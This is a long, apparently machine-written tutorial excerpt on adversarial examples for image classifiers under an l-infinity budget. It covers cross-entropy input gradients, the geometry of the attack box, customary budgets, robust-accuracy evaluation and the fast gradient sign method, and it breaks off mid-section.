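# Adversarial examples under an l-infinity budget: the attack set, projected gradient descent and random starts

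## Classifiers, input gradients and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within stated limits, so that a machine learning model labels it wrongly. Researchers have studied the problem most in image classification, where the alteration can be too faint to see, yet it changes the model's label for a photograph from "cat" to "dog". The usual limit is a budget, the largest amount by which any single pixel value may change. Researchers search within this budget for an image that the model gets wrong, most often with a method called projected gradient descent. The search needs a measure of how wrong the model is on an image and a way to tell which pixel values to raise and which to lower, both of which come from the standard methods for training neural networks.

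### Images as lists of numbers

An image classifier's input is a vector, a list of numbers with one for each pixel of a greyscale image or three for each pixel of a colour image. Most experiments in this field use MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. MNIST consists of greyscale handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, so each image is a vector of 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 consists of colour photographs in ten classes, 32 by 32 pixels, so each image is a vector of 3,072 numbers. These are stored, according to Alex Krizhevsky's page for the dataset, as 1,024 bytes of red, then 1,024 of green, then 1,024 of blue. ImageNet photographs are larger and vary in size, but they are usually cropped to 224 by 224 pixels, which makes each a vector of 150,528 numbers.

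A byte holds a whole number from 0 to 255. Most work on adversarial examples divides this number by 255, so that black is 0, full brightness is 1, and neighbouring levels are 1/255, or about 0.004, apart. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public ranking of attack-resistant classifiers, set the budget at eight levels (8/255) for CIFAR-10 and four levels (4/255) for ImageNet.

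Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, give a simple argument for limiting the change to each value separately. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to changes smaller than that. The common budgets are several times larger, so this argument alone doesn't justify them. Budgets are also directly comparable only when they use the same scale. The paper's best-known image uses a budget of 0.007, which was one 8-bit level after the network GoogLeNet had converted the pixels to its own range, but would be nearly two levels on a scale from 0 to 1.

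### From pixels to a loss

A classifier turns the pixel vector $x$ into one score per class. These scores, called logits, can be any real numbers, and the predicted label is the class with the highest one. The softmax function converts the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The cross-entropy loss then measures how badly the model did on an image whose correct class is $y$:

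$$L = -\ln p_y$$

The loss is near 0 when almost all the probability sits on the correct class, and it grows without limit as that probability shrinks.

Suppose a model with three classes receives a photograph of a cat and outputs logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and −1.0 for ship. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, which sum to 10.48, so the probabilities are 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. The loss is −ln 0.705, or 0.349. Someone then alters the pixels slightly, and the logits become 1.2, 1.5 and −1.0. The probabilities change to 0.406, 0.549 and 0.045, the loss rises to 0.900, and the predicted label changes from cat to dog.

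Adding 100 to all three logits would change nothing here, because only the differences between them matter. An equivalent formula, which Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, use, makes this plain:

$$L = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{z_i - z_y}\Big)$$

To raise the loss is to shrink the correct class's lead over the others, or to reverse it.

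A correctly labelled image can still have a higher loss than a mislabelled one. If the cat photograph had probabilities of 0.40 for cat and 0.30 for each of the other two classes, the model would label it correctly with a loss of 0.916, which is higher than the 0.900 of the mislabelled version above. With three classes, a loss under ln 2 (0.693) guarantees a correct label, a loss over ln 3 (1.099) guarantees a wrong one, and anything in between is compatible with either. Attackers still mostly maximise the loss because it responds to small changes in the pixels. The predicted label stays constant and then jumps, so it can't be used to work out which small changes bring the image closer to an error.

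### The input gradient

Training and attacking use the same loss but differentiate it with respect to different variables. Training holds the images fixed and changes the weights (the network's adjustable numbers). The weight gradient lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly, and the training algorithm repeatedly steps in the opposite direction to lower the loss, using batches of many images. An attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the pixels of one image. The input gradient, written $\nabla_x L$, lists how fast the loss would rise if each pixel value increased slightly, and the attacker steps in a direction that raises the loss.

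For cross-entropy the input gradient has a readable form:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_i \big(p_i - [i = y]\big)\, \nabla_x z_i$$

The bracket equals 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. In the first version of the cat example, the multipliers are −0.295 for cat, 0.260 for dog and 0.035 for ship. So the uphill direction lowers the cat logit and raises the other two, with more weight on dog, the likelier mistake.

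Suppose that raising one pixel value lowers the cat logit at a rate of 3 per unit, raises the dog logit at a rate of 2 and does not change the ship logit. The loss then rises at a rate of 0.295 × 3 + 0.260 × 2, or about 1.4 per unit. Raising the value by one brightness level, which is 1/255 of a unit, adds only about 0.0055 to the loss. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values to adjust, and the budget allows each to change by up to eight levels.

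Backpropagation, which computes weight gradients in training, also computes all 3,072 entries of the input gradient in a single backward pass. Estimating them by changing each value separately and measuring the loss would take thousands of runs of the network. Optimizing the input also involves far fewer variables than training. The network in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), which was trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, had 60 million weights, about 400 times the number of values in its input.

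Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the two problems into one expression:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $\delta$ is the change to the image and $S$ is the set of changes the attacker can make. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is adversarial training, which fits the weights to images that the attack has changed to maximise the loss.

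### The 2013 discovery

Attacks on classifiers are older than modern image networks. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) trace the research back to 2004 and credit adversarial examples themselves to the 2013 work of Battista Biggio's and Christian Szegedy's groups. The work of Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to deep networks.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" starts from an image and a chosen wrong label, and looks for the smallest change that makes the network output that label. The only hard constraint is that every pixel value must stay within its legal range. The paper uses a version of L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, that respects upper and lower limits on each variable. Work with a fixed budget instead limits the size of the change first, then maximises the loss within that limit.

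Goodfellow and colleagues recount that, on ImageNet, the changes needed to fool a network were so small that people could not tell the altered images from the originals. An image built to fool one network often fooled others with a different number of layers, and even networks trained on a different set of photographs. This is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are accidents of one particular set of weights, and it means that an attacker may not need access to the target model. Shallow softmax models were vulnerable too, so depth could not be the whole explanation.

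Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from this that a classifier can do very well on its test set without having learned the concepts that determine the correct label.

### Clean and robust accuracy

Computing an input gradient requires the model's weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights and knows everything else about the model. Real attackers often know less, but Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming white-box access, following the principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on its design staying secret. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands attackers who know less, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

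Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model labels correctly. Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share that it labels correctly under every change the attacker may make within the budget. Making no change is one of the attacker's options, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

Clean accuracy and robust accuracy can differ greatly. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard of RobustBench, at a budget of 8/255, an ordinarily trained network has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of 44.04%, and the top entry has 93.68% and 73.71%.

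Robust models have usually had lower clean accuracy than ordinarily trained ones. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found that the 98 robust models on that leaderboard averaged 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy. Their clean accuracy was, on average, 7.59 points lower than that of ordinarily trained networks with the same or a similar architecture. More than half of the comparisons used a similar architecture, and the gap was 7.92 points with exact matches only.

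### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

Every robust accuracy quoted so far is an upper bound. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, since anyone can check that the image it produces is within the budget and that the model mislabels it. If an attack fails, either no adversarial example exists or the search missed one, so some of the images counted as robust may not be.

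There are too many possible images to check them all. At 8/255 each of the 3,072 values can take up to 17 levels, which makes roughly $10^{3780}$ images around a single photograph. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for very small networks, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Random sampling is unlikely to find rare failures. If a system fails one time in a billion, in an example from Carlini and colleagues, a million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing it. They call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

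The leaderboard scores each model with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, and lowers the score if someone finds a stronger attack, even though the network hasn't changed. One entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when the evaluators added adversarial images made on the model it was derived from. Another, with an unusual activation function, fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. A third, MeanSparse, had 75.28% under AutoAttack, and Bunzel names it as the most robust model on that basis. RobustBench now gives 73.10% as its best known figure, which puts it second. Some designs are especially prone to such corrections because they make the gradients that an attacker uses unreliable without removing the adversarial examples.

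To prove that no attack within the budget can succeed on a test image, a certified method computes bounds on the logits that hold for every allowed perturbation of that image. The proof succeeds if the correct class has the highest logit even in the worst case these bounds allow. The share of test images that pass is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and the accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound.

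Melis and colleagues report upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy at 8/255 for a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network that they trained with certification in mind. The network kept 36.69% accuracy under attack, and a verifier certified 35.84%, so the bounds are less than one percentage point apart. Its clean accuracy was only 53.69%. The adversarially trained network that served as its teacher had higher accuracy both on clean images (73.55%) and under attack (41.99%), but its certified accuracy was about zero. The verifier failed to settle any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, which reflects the verifier's limits as much as the network's. The teacher may well be the more robust of the two, but its robust accuracy has no useful proven lower bound.

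## The l-infinity attack set and its geometry

In the training problem of Mądry and colleagues, S stands for the set of changes the attacker can make. Most work on image classifiers defines it by limiting every pixel value separately. Take an image $x$ with $d$ values, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and a budget $\varepsilon$ (epsilon). The attack set is then every image $z$ that satisfies

$$|z_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad 0 \le z_i \le 1 \quad \text{for every } i = 1, \dots, d.$$

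An attack may change each pixel value by at most ε, and every value must stay within the valid brightness range. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) uses the same definition.

Papers usually shorten the first condition to $\|z - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. The l-infinity norm of a vector is the largest absolute value among its entries, so the formula only restricts the largest change in any pixel value. Even if one value moves by ε, all the others can too.

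Together the two conditions confine each value to an interval, from the larger of 0 and $x_i - \varepsilon$ to the smaller of 1 and $x_i + \varepsilon$. With a budget of eight 8-bit levels, a value stored as 100 can range from 92 to 108, one stored as 3 from 0 to 11, and one stored as 255 from 247 to 255. The intervals are independent, so the set is a box. It is a rectangle for an image with two values and has 3,072 dimensions for a CIFAR-10 image. Without the pixel-range condition, the set is called an l-infinity ball, because it contains every point within l-infinity distance $\varepsilon$ of the original image. This ball is a cube with sides of length $2\varepsilon$, and the pixel-range condition removes any part of it with values below 0 or above 1. Clipping each value to its interval moves any point outside the set back into it.

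### The rest of the threat model

The box describes only which images the attacker may submit. A threat model also covers what the attacker wants and knows, and often how many times the attacker may run the model. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) specifies the attacker's goal and knowledge separately from the set. Its attacker wants any misclassification, has a budget ε, and has either the weights or only partial information about the model (a black-box attack). Many papers, including Croce and Hein's, use "threat model" for the set alone, so two results under "the same threat model" may assume quite different attackers.

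The attacker's goal can matter as much as the budget. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, so a model resists targeted attacks more easily. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) cites an ImageNet network that kept 35.8% accuracy under targeted attacks with many steps. According to *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018), no ImageNet network at the time could resist untargeted attacks on individual images at a budget of ten levels.

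Limits on queries matter mainly for black-box attacks. Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, needs only the model's output scores, and Croce and Hein give it 5,000 queries per image.

### Robust risk

Ordinary training minimises the expected loss on unaltered images. Robust risk is the expected loss at the worst point of each image's attack set:

$$\rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

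The quantity $\rho(\theta)$ is the average, over images $x$ with correct labels $y$ drawn from the distribution $D$, of the largest loss that any change $\delta$ in $S$ can cause in a network with weights $\theta$. For the l-infinity box, $S$ contains every $\delta$ that changes no pixel value by more than $\varepsilon$ and keeps $x + \delta$ within the pixel range. The full training problem, $\min_\theta \rho(\theta)$, is to find the weights that minimize this average. Mądry and colleagues trace such problems back to Abraham Wald, who worked on statistical decisions in the 1930s and 1940s.

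The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker may choose a different change for every image. *Universal Adversarial Training* studies the reverse order, where a single change has to work on many images. That attacker is much weaker, which is why the paper could train ImageNet networks against it at a budget of ten levels. The maximum is also inside the minimum, which expresses the white-box assumption that the attacker chooses after training has fixed the weights.

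If the loss $L$ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, robust risk is the share of images with at least one point in the box that the model gets wrong, which equals 1 minus the robust accuracy. A cross-entropy loss below ln 2 guarantees that the model predicts the correct label, so an image has no adversarial example if the highest loss in its box is below ln 2. An attack can't prove that the highest loss is below ln 2, because it may not find the point where the loss is highest.

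### Corners and typical points

At a corner of the box, every value has moved as far as it can. If every value in a CIFAR-10 image is at least ε from both ends of the pixel range, the box has $2^{3072}$ corners, more than $10^{924}$. The l2 (straight-line) distance from the image to a corner is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so $d$ changes of size ε give a distance of $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$.

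Most of the box lies closer to the original image than the corners do. In a point drawn uniformly at random, each value moves by an amount spread evenly between −ε and ε, and the average square of that amount is ε²/3. Adding up $d$ of these and taking the square root gives a typical distance of $\varepsilon\sqrt{d/3}$, or 58% of the distance to a corner. The standard deviation of the distance is about 0.26ε, regardless of the dimension. For CIFAR-10 that is 0.008 around a typical distance of 1.00, so nearly all of the box's volume lies in a thin shell.

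| Dataset | Budget ε | Values $d$ | l2 distance to a corner | l2 distance to a random point | Usual l2 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 784 | 8.40 | 4.85 | varies |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 3,072 | 1.74 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 4/255 | 150,528 | 6.09 | 3.51 | 3 |

The l2 budgets in the last column come from Croce and Hein. Both are smaller than the distance to a typical random point of the box, and the corners are farther still. Bunzel calls an l2 budget of 0.5 the weaker threat for CIFAR-10. The 20 models on the l2 leaderboard average 76.36% robust accuracy, compared with 53.44% on the l-infinity leaderboard.

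But the l2 set isn't contained in the box. An l2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image moves each value by only 2.3 levels, while the same change concentrated in a single value moves it by 127 levels, about sixteen times the box's limit. An l2 ball would need a radius of at most 0.031 to fit inside the box, and at least 1.74 to contain it. A model that resists every attack in one of the two usual sets may therefore still fail in the other.

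### The l1 and l0 sets

The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, so an l1 budget limits the total change across the image. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) uses budgets of 75 for l1, 2 for l2 and 4/255 for l-infinity. The l1 budget is enough to turn 75 values from black to white, or to change all 150,528 values by about an eighth of a level each. A corner of the l-infinity box at 4/255 has an l1 norm of about 2,361.

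The l0 "norm" counts how many values have changed and ignores by how much. An l0 attacker with a budget of ten can change up to ten values by any amount but must leave the rest unchanged, whereas an l-infinity attacker can change every value slightly. The point halfway between two images in the l0 set may have twice as many changed values as either, and so fall outside the set. The other three sets contain every point between any two of their members.

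Researchers can train a network against several attack sets at once, but it loses some accuracy on unaltered images. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) tests two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture. The network trained for l1 robustness labelled 87.06% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 81.74% for the network trained against l1, l2 and l-infinity changes together. The training methods came from different research groups, so some of that gap may have other causes.

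### Where the customary budgets came from

The MNIST budget of 0.3 and the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 come from Mądry and colleagues, who don't explain the exact numbers in their main text. They do point out an upper limit, since an attacker who can move every value by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, from which no classifier can recover a label. Uri Shaham and colleagues had earlier reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, which Mądry and colleagues cite as evidence against relying on FGSM, the single-step attack used to get that figure.

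A budget of 0.3 is well under this limit, but it is easy to counter on MNIST, where nearly every pixel is close to black or white. After any allowed change, a black background value is at most 0.3 and a white stroke value is at least 0.7, so rounding each value to 0 or 1 restores the original digit. Tramèr and colleagues note that this step makes models about as robust as adversarial training does. They suggest it may explain why success on MNIST was hard to repeat on ImageNet. No similar rounding step works on photographs because they contain many intermediate values.

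The ImageNet budget of 16 levels goes back to *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), in which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tried budgets from 2 to 128 levels. They then kept to 16 or fewer because people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all, and the attacks still caused many errors. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), the same three researchers found that a network trained at one fixed budget became robust only to that budget, so they drew the budget for each training image at random from between 0 and 16 levels. Tramèr and colleagues kept the limit of 16.

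These networks did well against single-step attacks but failed against stronger ones. *Adversarial Training for Free!* cites a baseline network from 2018 that had 3.1% accuracy under a 20-step targeted attack at 16 levels. For untargeted attacks, the paper used a smaller budget of two levels, at which one of its own networks kept about 36% accuracy. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reached 43% at the same budget.

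In 2019 there was no agreed l-infinity budget. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) still trained its baseline at 16/255, while *When NAS Meets Robustness* (2019) used 4/255. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) later described 4/255 as common practice.

Later results help explain why researchers settled on a small budget. *Fast Propagation is Better* (2023) reports results for the "free" training method at three budgets, with a separate network for each. Accuracy under a 50-step attack was 48.28% at two levels, 33.08% at four and 12.92% at eight. Clean accuracy also fell, from 68.37% to 52.09%.

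The original limit of 16 was based on what people could see, while the later limit of 4 was probably chosen because networks could learn to resist changes of that size. Croce and colleagues then fixed 4/255 for RobustBench. They say they take their budgets from the literature, where the aim is that no allowed change should alter the true label. This aim only sets an upper bound on ε, so it doesn't explain why the budget is 4/255 rather than 3/255.

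### Budgets in use in 2026

The customary l-infinity budgets are still standard. Of the 186 robust models in Bunzel's 2026 survey, 136 are on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards at 8/255, 30 are on the ImageNet leaderboard at 4/255, and only 20 are on an l2 leaderboard. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) calls l-infinity at 8/255 the most common case for CIFAR.

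Outside the leaderboards, researchers choose budgets to suit the question. Melis and colleagues, who want to prove robustness, not just show that attacks fail, add the smaller budgets of 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10, and use 1/255 for TinyImageNet. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026) tests subsets of ImageNet at both 4/255 and 8/255.

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, plot accuracy for budgets from 0 to 0.4 on MNIST and from 0 to 17/255 on CIFAR-10. Testing at a single budget can miss differences between models. At a budget near zero, all of the models would have looked fine, but at 0.20 on MNIST, their best model kept about 53% accuracy under projected gradient descent while the models without their constraint had fallen to almost zero.

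Undefended networks need to be tested at much smaller budgets. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), an undefended face classifier with 95.8% clean accuracy had 0% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.031, so the paper also tests 0.0025, 0.0005 and 0.00001. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare 42 pretrained networks at 0.375/255, because a larger budget would have left too few correct labels to tell the networks apart.

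### Whole levels and real numbers

Those last budgets are all smaller than one 8-bit level, so if the original is an 8-bit image, it is the only 8-bit image in the attack set. An attack at 0.375/255 measures how sensitive the network is to small input changes, which is useful for comparing networks, but saving the result as an ordinary 8-bit image file would not preserve the perturbation.

At 8/255, each value can take up to 17 levels, so the box contains many storable images. Attacks still search over real numbers because a gradient is of little direct use on a grid. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) explains that a deployed system accepts whole-level images and rescales them itself, so the attacker has to convert the real-valued result back into whole levels, which introduces an error.

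*Walking on the Edge* (2019) finds that this rounding error matters most for attacks that look for the smallest change that works. These stop just past the border between two classes, and rounding can push the image back across. With large changes, rounding makes almost no difference. Carlini and Wagner, whose attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) make very small changes, count an attack as successful only if it survives rounding. When rounding spoiled an attack, they could always repair it with a search that changed one pixel value at a time. *DMS* (2024) uses the gradient to decide how to turn each value into a whole number.

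If the original is an 8-bit image and the budget is a whole number of levels, both ends of every interval in the l-infinity box are whole levels, so rounding can't take a point out of the set. Rounding doesn't change a corner, because its coordinates are already whole levels.

A budget of 0.031 is about 7.9 levels, not a whole number. Some papers treat it as equal to 8/255 (about 0.03137), including *Auto-ART* (2026), which writes "0.031 (8/255)". The difference is about 1% for real-valued attacks, but it has a larger effect on 8-bit images. A change of eight levels exceeds 0.031, so each value has 15 possible levels instead of 17. If an attack moves a value by the full 0.031 and then rounds to the nearest level, the total change is eight levels, which exceeds the budget. *When NAS Meets Robustness* similarly gives 4/255 as 0.015, which is 3.8 levels.

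The effect on scores is small but not always negligible. The network of Mądry and colleagues loses about 43 points of accuracy as the budget rises from zero to eight levels, an average of 5.4 points per level. At that rate, a tenth of a level changes accuracy by about half a point, which would be enough to reverse the order of two defences that Croce and Hein report at 49.25% and 49.12% robust accuracy. They list models tested at 0.031 separately from those tested at 8/255.

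### Normalised and resized inputs

Mistakes with normalisation can be much larger. Many networks take inputs that have been normalised by subtracting the average brightness of each colour channel and dividing by its standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 0.25, a change of 8/255 to the normalised value changes the image by only two levels, so an evaluation that applied the budget to normalised values would test only a quarter of the stated ε. Limits of 0 and 1 would also be wrong for normalised values, which can be negative. Khan and colleagues avoid both problems by undoing the normalisation, running the attack on pixel values with the budget and the range from 0 to 1, and normalising the result before passing it to the network.

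The box can surround the image before or after resizing. Evaluations normally shrink and crop ImageNet photographs first and attack the result, but an attacker who uploads a full-size photograph has to act before the resizing. Under l-infinity this may make little difference. If resizing averages blocks of four pixels, and no original value moves by more than ε, then no average does either. The attacker can also move an average by ε by moving every value in its block by ε, provided that no value reaches the end of the pixel range. Under l2, moving the whole block is a change twice as large as moving the averaged value directly, so the same budget allows different changes at different resolutions. Resizing methods that also sharpen can amplify a change, so with them even the l-infinity budget does not carry over exactly.

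Networks also differ in the input size they expect. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the attacker's search space "not fully comparable" between models, but they apply 4/255 at every resolution, reasoning that the limit applies to each value separately. A network with 384 by 384 pixel inputs has almost three times as many values open to attack as one with 224 by 224 pixel inputs, and the corners of its box are at an l2 distance of 10.4 from the center instead of 6.1.

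Experiments in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) suggest that the effect of input size depends on the budget. Larger inputs were associated with better robustness at small budgets, but accuracy on them fell faster as the budget grew. With a JPEG compression defence, accuracy on the 224 by 224 ImageNet images was very poor at 8/255 and 16/255.

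## Why the attack steps along the sign of the gradient

An attacker who may change every pixel value by up to ε usually uses only the signs of the input gradient to choose the change. The attack raises a value if doing so increases the loss and lowers it if raising it would decrease the loss, regardless of how steep the slope is. If the loss is linear, no other change within the budget increases it more.

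### The best step for a linear loss

Let $g$ be the input gradient at the original image $x$. For a small change $\delta$,

$$L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{d} g_i \delta_i,$$

and the two sides are equal if the loss is linear. The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible while every $|\delta_i|$ stays at or below ε. Each term involves a single pixel value, and the budget limits each value separately, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. No term can exceed $\varepsilon|g_i|$. It reaches that figure at $\delta_i = \varepsilon$ if $g_i$ is positive and at $\delta_i = -\varepsilon$ if $g_i$ is negative. If $g_i$ is zero, the choice makes no difference. Adding up the terms gives

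$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \sum_i g_i \delta_i = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \varepsilon \|g\|_1, \quad \text{reached at } \delta = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g).$$

If the step takes some values out of the pixel range, clipping them still gives the best point of the box.

If three pixel values have slopes of 3, −1 and 0.2, the gain from the sign step is 3ε + 1ε + 0.2ε, or 4.2ε. The third value contributes very little, but moving it doesn't reduce how far the other two can move.

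Under an l2 budget, a large change to one value leaves less for the rest. If the straight-line length of the change is at most $r$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the gain to $r\|g\|_2$, and the attacker reaches this limit with $\delta = r\,g/\|g\|_2$. Each value then moves in proportion to its slope. Inside the l-infinity box, such a step leaves part of the budget unused. In the example, the longest such step that fits in the box changes the three values by ε, −ε/3 and ε/15, and gains only 3.35ε.

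*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives a rule for all lp norms that covers both results. To first order, the strongest attack with an lp budget of ε raises the loss by ε times the lq norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. An l-infinity budget therefore pairs with the l1 norm of the gradient, an l2 budget with the l2 norm, and an l1 budget with the l-infinity norm. The l1 case gives the l-infinity norm because the attacker does best by putting the whole change into the input value that affects the loss most.

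### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues turned the sign step into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

It needs only one gradient. A targeted attacker uses the loss for the chosen wrong label instead, and subtracts the step to lower it.

The same paper offers an explanation of why such small changes work. Suppose a linear unit computes $w^\top x$ from $n$ inputs, with weights of average magnitude $m$. The sign step changes the output by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1 = \varepsilon m n$. For fixed $\varepsilon$ and $m$, this change grows in proportion to $n$, so many tiny changes can add up to a large one. On a CIFAR-10 image with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, an average slope magnitude of about 0.01 is enough to raise a linear loss by 1, even though each of the 3,072 values contributes only about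 0.0003.

The formula makes vulnerability proportional to $n$ only if $m$ stays the same. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that networks usually start training with weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs. The average magnitude $m$ then shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the total effect grows like $\sqrt{n}$. A cropped ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same ε does an estimated 7 times as much damage. They prove the $\sqrt{n}$ growth for a wide class of untrained networks. In their experiments it persisted after training, although strong regularisation (penalties that keep the gradients small) weakened and eventually removed it.

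For logistic regression, FGSM is not an approximation at all. This model separates two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, with the loss

$$L = \ln\big(1 + e^{-y(w^\top x + b)}\big).$$

The image affects the loss only through the margin $y(w^\top x + b)$, and the loss rises whenever the margin falls. The lowest margin in the l-infinity ball is $y(w^\top x + b) - \varepsilon\|w\|_1$, and FGSM reaches it. If the original margin is greater than $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, no attack within the ball can make the model misclassify the image. Otherwise, FGSM can move the image at least to the decision boundary.

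Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell MNIST 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original digits and 99% after FGSM with a budget of 0.25. Since the attack is exact, the remaining 1% is the model's robust accuracy, not just an upper bound on it. The gradient is always a multiple of $w$, so every 3 receives the same pattern of changes and every 7 the opposite pattern. To a person, the pattern looks unrelated to 3s or 7s.

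Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough, because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. At the same budget, FGSM gave an error rate of 89.4% on a maxout network, which is built from piecewise linear units. When they moved one image along the sign direction, the network's logits also changed in a clearly piecewise linear way. These results support their account for ordinarily trained networks, but don't show that one step finds the worst image in the box.

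### Why random noise does so little

Suppose that each $\delta_i$ is an independent random number spread evenly between −ε and ε. Its average is zero, so on a linear loss the expected gain is zero as well. Its variance is ε²/3, so the gain has a variance of $\varepsilon^2\|g\|_2^2/3$ and a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\varepsilon\|g\|_2}{\sqrt{3}}.$$

To compare this with the sign step, assume the 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 gradient follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. Their average magnitude is then $s\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.798s$.

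- The l1 norm is about 3,072 × 0.798$s$ = 2,451$s$, so the sign step gains 2,451ε$s$.
- The l2 norm is about √3,072 × $s$ = 55.4$s$, so the noise has a standard deviation of 55.4ε$s$/√3 = 32.0ε$s$.
- The ratio is 2,451/32.0, or about 77.

If the sign step raises the loss by 1, the noise typically moves it by about 0.013, and is as likely to lower it as raise it. A random draw that gained even half as much as the sign step would be 38 standard deviations from the mean, so drawing more samples is not a practical way to find one. Noise that moves every value by the full ε in a random direction does only slightly better, typically changing the loss by 1/44 as much as the sign step. The sign step does better mostly because its 3,072 small effects all raise the loss, while those of noise mostly cancel.

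Real gradients aren't Gaussian, and the ratio depends on how evenly the slopes are spread. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) compares the size of noise that changes a linear classifier's label with the smallest adversarial change that does so. For l-infinity noise, the ratio is of the order of $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$. This is about $0.8\sqrt{d}$ with random weights, but falls to 1 if the classifier uses only one input value, because there is then no noise from other inputs to cancel. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had proved a factor of $\sqrt{d}$ for linear classifiers under straight-line distance. Franceschi and colleagues extended the result to classifiers whose decision boundary is nearly flat close to the image, and their predictions fitted deep image networks well. The theory also explains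 why rounding pixel values to fewer brightness levels hardly affects these networks, since rounding errors resemble uniform noise.

Random noise is also a poor substitute for FGSM examples in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on digits with random changes of up to 0.25 per pixel value. The error rate on FGSM examples was 89.4% for the network trained without noise, 90.4% with uniform noise and 86.2% with random changes of exactly ±0.25. Training on FGSM examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

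### Does the sign throw away too much?

The main objection to the sign step is that it treats a very steep slope and a barely noticeable one alike. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, express the distortion as the angle θ between the gradient and its sign:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\|g\|_1}{\sqrt{d}\,\|g\|_2}$$

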